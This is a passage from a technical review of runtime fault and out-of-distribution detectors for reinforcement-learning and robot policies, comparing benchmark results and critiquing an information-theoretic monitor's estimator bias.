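Σ is the covariance matrix of the healthy data, and the small term λI ensures that the inverse exists. Suppose two sensors each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Ignoring λ, readings of 2 and 2 score 4.2, while readings of 2 and −2 score 80. Each sensor is equally far from its average in both cases, but the second pair scores higher because healthy readings from these sensors almost never differ by that much.

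*Rolling time-series features* summarise the last L steps with statistics such as the mean, variance, slope and autocorrelation. The detector then measures how unusual these statistics are. This can reveal a sensor that has frozen at a normal value, because the variance of its readings drops to zero.

A *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) addresses the question about the next state. Several neural networks learn from healthy data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a probability distribution, from which the detector draws several guesses ŝ. The score is the squared error of the best guess:

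z = the smallest value of ‖s′ − ŝ‖² over all networks and guesses

A transition therefore gets a high score only if none of the guesses came close.

*Ensemble disagreement* uses similar networks but measures the spread of their predictions:

z = the average of ‖ŝ(m) − s̄‖² over the networks m

where ŝ(m) is the prediction of network m and s̄ is the average prediction. The networks tend to disagree where they had little training data. However, the actual next state doesn't appear in the formula. If a weak motor leaves the robot in a familiar posture, all the networks can make the same wrong prediction, and the disagreement stays low.

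CUSUM can run on any of these scores, just as it can on the reward:

g = max(0, previous g + e − ν − k)

Here e is the monitored quantity, ν is its healthy average and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from adding up. Hafez and colleagues instead measure how much information the parts of a transition share.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

Researchers usually report the quality of a score as its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it can't show when an alarm would sound.

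Comparing detection scores from faulty steps with those from earlier steps can be misleading if the faulty steps all come late in an episode, because scores often change during a healthy episode too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a sequence, so this comparison can produce a detection even when the fault has no effect.

 

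Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by splitting healthy episodes at the point where a fault would have begun. One detector, which tracks how quickly similar trajectories move apart, reached an AUROC of 0.812 even though there was no fault. The researchers therefore compared each faulty step with the same time step of a matching healthy run. Under this *matched-time* comparison, the detector's average AUROC on real faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

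### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Earlier benchmarks for RL, such as *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), altered the physics of simulated tasks or corrupted the observations. Mittag and colleagues' OOD-RL-Bench covers both kinds of fault and adds a matched-time comparison. Their test uses LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft fires its engines to land safely. The policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions. They froze one trained policy, fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free runs, and recorded 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and faults started at step 166.

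| Detector | Average AUROC | Healthy steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Rolling time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Density of healthy data | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing compressed data) | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
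| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

CUSUM did no better than guessing, despite its strong theoretical record. The theory assumes that healthy data follow a known distribution, but a lander's readings change as it descends, so a running total of deviations from one fixed average can climb even in a healthy flight. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to another detector's output and found that it substantially shortened the detection time, so CUSUM's performance depends heavily on its input.

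The best detector depended on the fault:

| Fault | Where the researchers applied it | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensors that drop to zero at random | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | Density | 0.997 |
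| Delayed readings | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Live flight | Density | 0.919 |
| Larger movement at every step | Live flight | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Larger movement, phased in over 200 steps | Live flight | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Larger movement only when the main engine fires | Live flight | PEDM | 0.636 |

Although the stuck engine is a fault in the machine, a detector that ignores actions performed best at finding it. Repeating the wrong action soon carried the lander into unusual states. The feedback loop made the fault easier to detect by turning a change in the dynamics into a change in the observations.

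For the five faults in recordings, the policy flew a healthy lander and the researchers altered the log afterwards. The policy never reacted to the false readings, so these tests leave out both compensation and compounding errors. A delay that the policy reacts to could look quite different. In the example with u = −1.1x, receiving readings one step late makes the control loop unstable, and the swings grow by about 5% per step. Even a detector that examines single readings would soon notice them. The score of 0.697 for delayed readings is therefore weak evidence of how easily a detector would find a delay in a working machine.

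The fault in the main engine may be easier to detect than its score of 0.636 suggests, because the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps on which the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that recognised all of those and guessed on the rest would score only 0.65.

Small changes in dynamics were hard to detect even when they affected every step. When the lander moved 15% further per step than normal, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.608. It reached 0.927 only when the movement was 2.2 times normal. The result at 15% is more relevant to an operator who hopes to catch a motor's decline early.

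All these figures come from one environment and one policy. The ranking might change for a walking robot, whose normal motion repeats, or for a policy that takes camera images as input.

### A good score with a late alarm

PEDM separated faulty steps from healthy ones better than any other detector, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the largest error in a held-out set of healthy transitions. Many faulty steps had larger errors than the healthy steps at the same moment but did not exceed that threshold. When the lander moved too far at every step, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series features took 27 and had an AUROC almost as high (0.899 against 0.927). When only the main engine was affected, PEDM never raised an alarm.

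A short detection delay can be just as misleading, as it was in the tests on smoothed returns. For the main-engine fault, CUSUM had the shortest average delay, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Most detectors in the benchmark used a high percentile of healthy scores as their threshold. If that were the 99th percentile and successive scores were independent, a detector would raise a false alarm about once every 100 steps on a healthy flight, so it could have an average delay of 146 steps without any ability to detect the fault.

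### From 794 features to two

Much of the early work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in RL used noise that is independent from step to step. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes a run of similar errors. Detectors based on one-step prediction can miss such errors because consecutive observations contain nearly the same error. In a machine that moves only slightly per step, the prediction error includes roughly the change in the noise from one step to the next. If the noise has variance v, that change has variance 2v when the noise is independent between steps, but only 0.1v when the correlation between steps is 0.95.

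The DEXTER detector computes 794 time-series features for each sensor over a rolling window. It scores them with an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that splits the data at random places and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace the 794 features with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other is the similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it:

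similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are constants. The researchers set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on separate episodes. With σ = 1, ten equal readings have a similarity of 1.5. If the latest reading jumps by 0.5, d is 2.25 and the similarity falls to 0.16, although the mean moves by only 0.05. If all ten readings move by 0.5 together, the similarity stays at 1.5 and the mean reveals the change. The two statistics therefore cover each other's gaps. On a cart that balances a pole, with light correlated noise, the mean alone had an AUROC of 0.80 and the similarity alone 0.70, while together they reached 0.90.

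DEEDEE took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for PEDM and twenty for DEXTER. In 24 tests with correlated noise, it scored higher than PEDM in 23 and higher than DEXTER in 16. But DEEDEE uses only observations, which put it at a disadvantage when severe faults affected the actions or forces on a simulated reaching arm. In those tests, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99.

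These tests compared steps after the fault with steps before it in the same episode, which is the comparison that Mittag and colleagues warn about. On a simulated arm that pushes an object, DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of ten faults, whether the fault was minor or severe. A detector that responded mainly to the fault would normally score higher on more severe faults, so these nearly constant scores raise some concern that DEEDEE was responding mainly to the stage of the episode.

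### Can a detector guarantee that it will catch a fault?

To detect out-of-distribution (OOD) transitions, Prashant and colleagues train five neural networks to compress and reconstruct each next state, given the state before it. The networks don't need the action as an input because the policy is frozen, so the state largely determines the action. The researchers set the threshold at a chosen quantile δ of the reconstruction errors on healthy transitions, and count a new transition as OOD if all five errors reach it. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

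The calibration uses only healthy data, so it can't show how large the errors will be under an unknown fault. The claim also needs the assumption that faulty transitions produce errors at least as large as healthy ones. That is plausible for most faults, but a fault that damped the movements the networks predict worst could produce smaller errors.

The guarantee also leads to many false alarms. With δ = 0.05, a transition escapes the alarm only if at least one of its five errors is among the smallest 5% of healthy errors. The detector would flag 77% of healthy transitions if the five errors were independent, and 95% if they always rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce it. This also reduces alarms on faulty transitions whose errors resemble healthy ones.

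The method did well when its score was evaluated without a fixed threshold. In four simulated environments with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. PEDM's AUROC on LunarLander was 0.648 in these tests but 0.874 in OOD-RL-Bench, so AUROC figures are not comparable across papers that use different faults and policies.

### Robot policies that run without a reward

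Some of the most practical detectors monitor robot arms that operate without a reward signal. The policies in these studies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not through RL. They are *generative*, meaning the same observation can lead to different actions, and they plan a short sequence of actions at a time. Both properties give a monitor more to measure.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. The robot carries out the first few actions of a plan and then makes a new one, so the two plans overlap in time. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time the robot plans, measures the distance between consecutive sets over the overlapping actions, and adds up these distances as the episode proceeds. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the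 left and on the right builds up a high total.

A policy can also fail consistently, for instance by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check video of the robot for progress on the task. In tests dominated by such failures, the check on plans caught 44% of them, and the two checks together caught 93%. In trials with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failures and one of the ten successes. Agia and colleagues say the method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

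*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method meant to give earlier warnings. It raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

To measure novelty, FIPER uses two neural networks. One has random, fixed parameters, and the other learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

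novelty = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

where g is the fixed network, f is the trained one and O is the recent observations. The trained network has had no practice on unfamiliar observations, so the distance there is usually larger.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans for the same observation and calculates the *entropy* of the actions at each future step, a measure of how widely they are spread over the possible values. Variance would be misleading because it can fall when the policy becomes less certain. Suppose half the sampled actions are −1 and half are +1, because the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. If the actions are instead spread evenly over ten intervals between −1 and 1, the policy is less certain, but the variance drops to 0.33 while the entropy rises to 2.3.

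FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues argue that a total that grows throughout the episode detects failures largely because failed runs last longer. On five tasks, three simulated and two real, FIPER detected 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs. The average of these two rates was 0.78, higher than for any of the four rival methods, and the mean alarm time was 30% of the maximum episode length. For Sentinel's plan-agreement check, the corresponding figures were 0.68 and 42%.

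Calibrating FIPER on successful runs can limit false alarms to a chosen rate, but not with the threshold that produced those results. With a threshold that does guarantee the limit, FIPER caught 72% of failures, taking 47% of the episode to do so, and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs. The limit also applies only to successful runs from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such guarantees don't necessarily hold when the deployment distribution changes, which is when the operator needs the detector.

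An RL policy that gives one fixed action for each observation has no spread of actions to measure, so only the novelty score would apply directly. Römer and colleagues leave RL to future work.

### Novelty is not harm

An operator usually wants to know whether the robot will fail, but an OOD detector shows only that something is different. A policy may succeed despite unfamiliar observations, as Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, and it may fail in surroundings that look familiar.

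In one test of Sentinel, two simulated robots had to close a box whose size differed from the boxes in the demonstrations, and they still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from successful runs flagged all of these successes. They had correctly detected the new boxes, but their alarms did not help predict which runs would fail. The check on plans flagged 99% of the failures and 7% of the successes. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, image novelty predicted failure well. Agia and colleagues attribute this to a correlation that happened to hold for that task.

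A policy can also fail while its observations look familiar. A robot that stalls in a common posture may produce ordinary images until time runs out. FIPER raises an alarm only when it detects both novelty and uncertainty, which reduces false alarms but makes such a failure easier to miss. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, FIPER caught every failure but also raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs.

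Detectors of changed dynamics can also raise an alarm when performance has not fallen. The robot that switched from the left aisle to the right one went through very different transitions, but its return did not fall. With the strong controller u = −1.9x, moderate wear even improved the reward. Even a perfect detector would raise an alarm in both cases.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the factory robot fails in 20 of every 1,000 runs, and a monitor detects failures and raises false alarms at the rates FIPER achieved in its main results. It would correctly flag 18 failures and wrongly flag 343 successes, so about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Staff who find nothing wrong after most alarms may start to ignore the monitor. The false alarm rate could well be lower in a factory where conditions vary less than in FIPER's tests.

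However, a successful run doesn't prove that a shift was harmless. When the worn actuator has lost a fifth of its effectiveness, the machine still works but has lost about a quarter of its stability margin. Studies that label alarms by the outcome of the run would count an alarm at that point as false, even though it is the early warning the operator wanted. The objection is therefore strongest for shifts that leave the machine intact, such as new lighting or an unfamiliar box, and weaker for wear that will continue.

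Operators can remove some harmless alarms by including known variations, such as different loads and times of day, in the healthy reference data. However, a detector whose reference data includes heavy loads may miss a weak motor, which can produce similar movements. Operators who have examples of failures can also train a monitor to predict failure directly. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* recommends testing such a monitor on types of shift that were absent from its training data, because it may only have learned to recognise the particular disturbance that caused the failures in that data. Statistical tests for harmful shift are also meant to tie the alarm to a loss of performance.

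## Measuring the information shared by agent and environment

An out-of-distribution detector can flag a transition as unusual without indicating whether a sensor or a motor is at fault. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) tried to distinguish sensor faults from motor faults by measuring how much information each part of a transition carries about the others. They later developed this idea into the monitor that outperformed a reward average in the trials on 21 simulated runners.

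### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable X is a measure of how uncertain its value is. In bits,

H(X) = the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)) over all values x

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a quantity that never changes has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

MI(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

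Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose the factory robot steps left or right equally often. A healthy motor sends it the wrong way one time in ten, and a noisy motor one time in five.

| Command, then actual step | Healthy motor | Noisy motor |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Left, right | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Right, left | 0.05 | 0.10 |
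| Right, right | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of the command | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the pair | 1.47 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits |

The fault roughly halves the mutual information. Someone who counted only the commands, or only the steps, would notice nothing.

### A noisy sensor or a noisy motor?

Reid and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target, froze its policy and ran it for another 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began adding random noise with a variance of 0.1 to either the observations or the actions. To make the data discrete, they mapped each observation to one of 1,000 symbols and each action to one of 343. They then calculated the mutual information over the latest 2,000 steps. In their notation, S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation.

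| Mutual information between | Change with motor noise (bits) | Change with sensor noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and action, MI(S;A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next observation, MI(A;S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| Observation–action pair and next observation, MI(S,A;S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| Observation and next observation, MI(S;S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |

The last row appears to give the deepest drop during the run, so it may not be comparable with the others.

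Reid and colleagues conclude that motor noise leaves the link between observation and action intact, while sensor noise disrupts every link. In their abstract, they describe "pronounced drops in state-action coupling" under sensor noise, but the measured drop was 0.058 bits, about 2% of the 2.83 bits that observation and action shared at the end of training. A small drop makes sense if the log contains the noisy readings, because the policy acts on those readings and they still predict its actions.

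The remaining difference is that sensor noise caused larger drops, possibly because it was the more severe fault. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of 0.32, so if the noise was in the same units as the distances, a typical error was three times the maximum distance from the target that counted as a success. When the researchers raised the variance of the motor noise to 1.0, the drop in MI(S;S′) grew from 0.80 to 1.32 bits. A severe motor fault might therefore look like a moderate sensor fault. The detailed results also come from one representative run, although the researchers found similar patterns in four runs.

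### One ratio for the whole loop

Hafez and colleagues combine these quantities into a ratio called *bipredictability*:

P = MI(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The numerator measures how much the observation and action together reveal about the next observation. The denominator is the sum of the uncertainty in all three. Reid and colleagues' published figures for the robot arm at the end of training give P = 1.93/(4.44 + 6.68 + 4.44) = 0.12.

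P can't exceed 0.5. The observation and action can't reveal more about the next observation than there is to know, so MI(S,A;S′) ≤ H(S′). Nor can the mutual information exceed the entropy of the observation–action pair, which is at most H(S) + H(A). Adding the two inequalities gives

2 × MI(S,A;S′) ≤ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)

and dividing by twice the right-hand side gives P ≤ 1/2.

Two more quantities describe the uncertainty that remains. The *forward uncertainty* is how uncertain the next observation is when the current observation and action are known. The *backward uncertainty* is how uncertain the observation and action are when only the next observation is known:

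Hf = H(S′ | S,A) = H(S′) − MI(S,A;S′)

Hb = H(S,A | S′) = H(S,A) − MI(S,A;S′)

Imagine a robot that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stay in its aisle or cross to the other one, and always does what it decided. Its current aisle and action determine its next aisle, so Hf is zero. Its next aisle alone doesn't reveal whether it stayed or crossed, so Hb is 1 bit. The observation, action and next observation each have 1 bit of entropy, and MI(S,A;S′) is also 1 bit, so P is 1/3.

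The definitions also give an exact breakdown of the denominator:

H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) = 2 × MI(S,A;S′) + Hf + Hb + MI(S;A)

P reaches 0.5 only if the last three terms are all zero. An agent that responds to what it observes has MI(S;A) above zero, so its P must be below 0.5. Hafez and colleagues call this reduction the "informational cost of agency". Backward uncertainty lowered the robot arm's P the most, contributing 6.4 of the 15.6 bits in the denominator. MI(S;A), the link between observation and action, contributed 2.8 bits, and forward uncertainty contributed 2.5.

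### The Information Digital Twin

Hafez and colleagues call their monitor the *Information Digital Twin*. It receives copies of the agent's observations and actions, and needs neither the reward nor access to the policy's network. It only counts symbols, so there is no model to train. It calculates P, Hf, Hb and the difference ΔH = Hf − Hb over each 300-step window. During a healthy period, it records the mean and standard deviation of each measure. Afterwards, it raises an alarm if any of the four is more than three standard deviations above or below its mean.

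Of the 21 frozen HalfCheetah agents, 11 had trained with a method called SAC and ten with PPO. Each ran for 50 episodes, with a disturbance from episode 15 onwards. There were eight disturbances:

- noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions
- noise of 1% or 3% on the observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso
- gravity 10% stronger than normal

The researchers turned the readings into symbols by dividing each variable's range into three bins of equal width, grouping the variables by body part and joining the bins in each group. The table breaks down the results of the 168 trials.

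| Monitored quantity | Trials with an alarm | Median delay (windows) | Median delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73.2% | 74 | 3,700 |
| Forward uncertainty (Hf) | 70.8% | 69 | 3,450 |
| Backward uncertainty (Hb) | 69.6% | 75 | 3,750 |
| Difference (ΔH) | 69.0% | 67 | 3,350 |
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 42 | 2,100 |
| Average reward | 44.0% | 184 | 9,200 |

The combined monitor typically raised an alarm after about two episodes, compared with nine for the reward. But the reward's median delay covers only the trials in which it crossed its threshold, which were fewer than half. If missed disturbances counted as infinitely late, its median delay would be infinite.

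### Four chances against one

Comparing P alone with the reward reduces the gap in detection from 45 percentage points to 29. That is still a large advantage, but it was clearer for the SAC agents than for the PPO agents. For SAC, the disturbances moved the four measures by an average of 0.93 to 1.02 baseline standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for the reward. For PPO, they moved all four measures and the reward by about 0.5. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's advantage for PPO came from combining the four measures.

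These average shifts are well below the three standard deviations needed for an alarm. Some disturbances no doubt caused much larger shifts, but many alarms probably came from a brief peak during a long run. The measure can also peak like this without a disturbance, and without undisturbed test runs, we can only roughly estimate how often.

The disturbance lasted 36,000 steps, or 120 windows without overlap. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, each would be more than three standard deviations from the mean with probability 0.0027. A measure that the disturbance did not affect would then raise at least one alarm with probability

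1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ = 0.28

For four such measures, the probability of an alarm would range from 28%, if they always crossed together, to 73%, if they were independent. The baseline covers only about 47 separate windows, so its standard deviation could easily be off by 10%. If it were 10% too low, the 28% would rise to 57%.

The real monitor also took a reading every 50 steps, which gave it about 720 overlapping windows and more chances to cross the threshold. If each reading behaved like an average of independent steps, a single healthy measure would raise a false alarm in roughly two runs out of three. That can't be true of the reward, which crossed its threshold in only 44% of runs even with the disturbances present. These simple assumptions don't give a reliable false alarm rate. Measuring it would require running the same agents for 50 undisturbed episodes and counting the alarms.

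The four measures had median delays of only 67 to 75 windows, which suggests that most of the detections were real. False alarms would be spread over the whole run, so with a 28% chance of a false alarm, the median delay among the runs that had one would be about 330 windows.

It is also unclear which agents the results include. In a companion paper on the same experiment, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) report that they excluded five of the 21 agents from the detection analysis because their returns were unstable before the disturbance. Eight trials for each of the remaining 16 agents would make 128, but both papers give results for 168. The exclusion matters in practice because an operator can't exclude a robot whose baseline is unstable.

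Besides the covariance-weighted reward tests, a fairer comparison would include a dynamics-model detector, which also uses transitions.

### A changed loop may be as safe as before

With 1% noise on the observations, P and Hf crossed their thresholds while the reward stayed in its normal range. Hafez and colleagues interpret this as silent degradation that the policy was partly compensating for. But the noise changes S directly, so P and Hf could change even if the runner was as stable as before.

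The researchers could have tested whether the alarms indicate lost stability by pushing the disturbed runners harder and harder until they failed. If runners with an alarm failed under a weaker push than those without one, the alarm would be evidence of a smaller stability margin. Without such a test, the 89.3% measures only how often the alarms detected disturbances, some of which may have been harmless.

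Hafez and colleagues also suggest using P and the reward together. If the reward falls while P stays level, the task may have become harder without any damage to the link between agent and environment, and it may be reasonable to keep the agent running. This would be useful to an operator, but it works only if damage reliably changes P.

### Damage that raises P, and changes that leave it alone

Entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcome has which probability. The robot that switched aisles still makes its more common choice nine times in ten, so the entropy of that choice is still 0.47 bits. If the aisles are otherwise alike, all four measures stay the same. A detector that had learned to predict the next observation would detect the change after a few departures.

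Hafez and colleagues describe higher values of P as tighter coupling between agent and environment. In the worn-actuator example, however, damage increases the mutual information. The deviation there follows next x = p·x + w, and the command is a fixed multiple of x, so it reveals nothing that x doesn't. For normally distributed noise, successive deviations share

MI = ½ × log₂[1/(1 − p²)]

The current deviation and the next share 0.007 bits of information when the actuator is healthy, 0.078 bits when it has lost a fifth of its effectiveness, and 0.62 bits when it has lost three-fifths. A strong controller removes most of a deviation within one step, so the current deviation is little help in predicting the next. A weakened controller leaves more of it, which makes the next deviation easier to predict.

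The monitor could still detect this fault, because it raises an alarm whether P rises or falls. Hafez and colleagues interpret a fall in P as a loss of coherence and a rise as rigidity. Neither interpretation would help an engineer recognise a worn motor, and anyone who took a high P as a sign of health would be reassured as the machine approached instability.

### Where the value of one-third may come from

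The 21 runners had an average P of 0.33 before the disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Hafez and colleagues regard this as measuring the cost of agency and report values near 1/3 in systems as different as language models in conversation. Their theory requires P to be below 0.5 for a responsive agent but doesn't predict 1/3. The robot arm's value of 0.12 doesn't fit the pattern, although that figure includes data from throughout its training.

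Short windows are another possible explanation. The monitor estimates each probability as the share of steps in the window on which a symbol appears. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) calls this the plug-in method and explains that, with limited data, it tends to underestimate entropy and overestimate mutual information. The overestimate arises because chance differences between small samples look like real relationships. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found in simulations of nerve cells that the overestimate shrinks with more samples and grows with more bins.

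The extreme case is a window in which no symbol appears twice. Each of the 300 observations then has an estimated probability of 1/300, which gives an entropy of log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits. The actions and the next observations have the same entropy, and so do their combinations. The estimated mutual information is therefore

8.23 + 8.23 − 8.23 = 8.23 bits

and P = 8.23/(3 × 8.23) = 1/3 exactly. Three columns of unrelated random numbers would give the same result if no number appeared twice in a column.

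HalfCheetah has 17 observation variables and six action variables. With three bins per variable, there are about 129 million possible observations and 729 possible actions. Grouping by body part reduces these numbers if the monitor analyses each part separately, but one leg still has six observation variables and three motors, which allow about 14 million combinations of observation, action and next observation. A running gait repeats, so it would use only a small fraction of them, but 300 steps is still a small sample. According to *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, even independent variables tend to look correlated when there are only about as many samples as joint states.

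Some windows must have contained repeats, because ΔH would otherwise be zero, and the runners' average was −0.56. But a nearly saturated window could still produce both reported averages. Suppose some observations and some actions repeat, so that H(S), H(A) and H(S′) are each 7.67 bits, but no observation–action pair appears twice. The pairs then have an entropy of 8.23 bits, and ΔH is 7.67 − 8.23 = −0.56. The estimated mutual information is 7.67 bits, which makes P exactly 1/3. The average of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence for a general law of agency, although the real windows may not have been like this, and 1/3 can also be a true value, as it is for the coin-tossing robot.

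The researchers could help settle the matter by shuffling the next observations within each window and calculating P again. Shuffling destroys any real connection with the observations and actions, so any mutual information that remained would come from the small sample. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* likewise recommends significance tests when comparing information values, because limited data can give a positive result when the true value is zero.

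Estimators that avoid bins can also be biased. One such estimator uses the distances between neighbouring samples. In *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, Gorle and Weissman (2026) proved that its bias can persist as the sample grows if the relationship between the variables becomes nearly deterministic at the same time.

Biased estimates can still help detect change, because the monitor compares each agent with its own healthy baseline and a constant bias doesn't affect the comparison. But a disturbance may also change the bias. Noise spreads the observations over more symbols, leaving fewer repeats in each window. In the robot-arm study, the number of different observation symbols rose temporarily from about 27 to about 38 after sensor noise began. An alarm on P could therefore be a response to more varied readings, which an operator could detect more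 simply by counting the different symbols in each window.

The companion paper also reports an average P of about 0.47 for a simulated double pendulum, a system without an agent. The researchers take this as confirmation that passive systems come close to the limit of 0.5. They sampled the pendulum 1,000 times a second, so most consecutive samples probably fell in the same bin. Almost any system that moves slowly compared with the sampling rate would score near 0.5.

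### What the difference between the uncertainties measures

Hafez and colleagues define ΔH as forward uncertainty minus backward uncertainty (Hf − Hb) and intend it to help locate a fault. They associate a rise in forward uncertainty with changes in the environment and a rise in backward uncertainty with changes in the agent. The runners' average ΔH was −0.56, which means that backward uncertainty was greater, but Hafez and colleagues interpret it as meaning that forward uncertainty was greater. They interpret the sign correctly in their companion paper.

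There is a deeper problem with using ΔH to find the source of a fault. Subtracting the definition of Hb from that of Hf cancels the mutual information:

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A)

The next observation at one step is the current observation at the following step, so the lists of S and S′ in a window are almost identical and have nearly the same entropy. This gives

ΔH ≈ H(S) − H(S,A) = −H(A | S)

ΔH is therefore almost exactly the negative of the uncertainty about the action when the observation is known. For the robot arm, the action had an entropy of 6.68 bits and shared 2.83 bits with the observation, which leaves 3.85 bits of uncertainty, and ΔH was −3.85 bits.

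ΔH thus describes how varied the agent's actions are for a given observation symbol. It can change after a fault, such as when the robot starts to visit states in which its actions vary more, but it doesn't directly measure how the environment responds to an action. The double pendulum had a ΔH of almost exactly zero because it has no actions, which makes ΔH the difference between the entropies of two nearly identical lists.

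### The researchers' answers

Hafez and colleagues defend their choice of three bins as the one that worked best of those they tried. Four bins made the entropy estimates unreliable, and bins holding equal numbers of samples produced flat, uninformative measures. Both failures are consistent with too few repeated symbols. Extra bins create more possible symbols, and equally full bins spread the data over them as evenly as possible. If hardly any symbols repeat, P stays close to 1/3 whatever the agent does.

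They also acknowledge that they tested the complete monitor in only one environment and chose the length and spacing of the windows by experiment. A window of 300 steps might be too long for a faster machine or too short for one with more sensors. However, they did not tune the alarm threshold for each disturbance, so the detection rates don't depend on knowing the fault in advance.

The part of the design that would respond to an alarm exists only as a specification. It would filter the observations when forward uncertainty dominates and damp the actions when backward uncertainty does, but the researchers have not worked out the rule for doing so. After a mistaken diagnosis, the system could damp the actions of a machine that is already struggling to balance and make it fall. The researchers also leave diagnosis for future work, so it is still unknown whether these measures can distinguish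 a faulty sensor from a faulty motor, which was the aim of the robot-arm study.

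## Slow recovery as a warning of lost stability

Recovery time is more closely tied to stability than the information measures are, since they can change even when the loop stays just as safe. If the factory robot takes longer to straighten up after a nudge than it did last month, it has probably moved closer to instability. This lengthening of recovery as a system approaches a tipping point is called *critical slowing down*, and researchers also look for it in ecosystems and ocean currents.

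Noise disturbs the machine all the time, so nobody has to nudge it to see how quickly it recovers. As recovery slows, each deviation lasts longer and consecutive samples become more alike. The *lag-1 autocorrelation* (AC1), the correlation of a signal with itself one sample earlier, therefore rises towards 1. The variance also grows, because old deviations are still fading when new ones arrive.

### From recovery time to correlation

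In the worn-actuator example, each step multiplies a deviation by the closed-loop coefficient p, which is also the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1). A deviation therefore takes ln 0.1/ln p steps to shrink to a tenth of its size.

| Actuator effectiveness (e) | AC1 (p) | Steps to shrink to a tenth | AC1 after subtracting a four-sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.16 |
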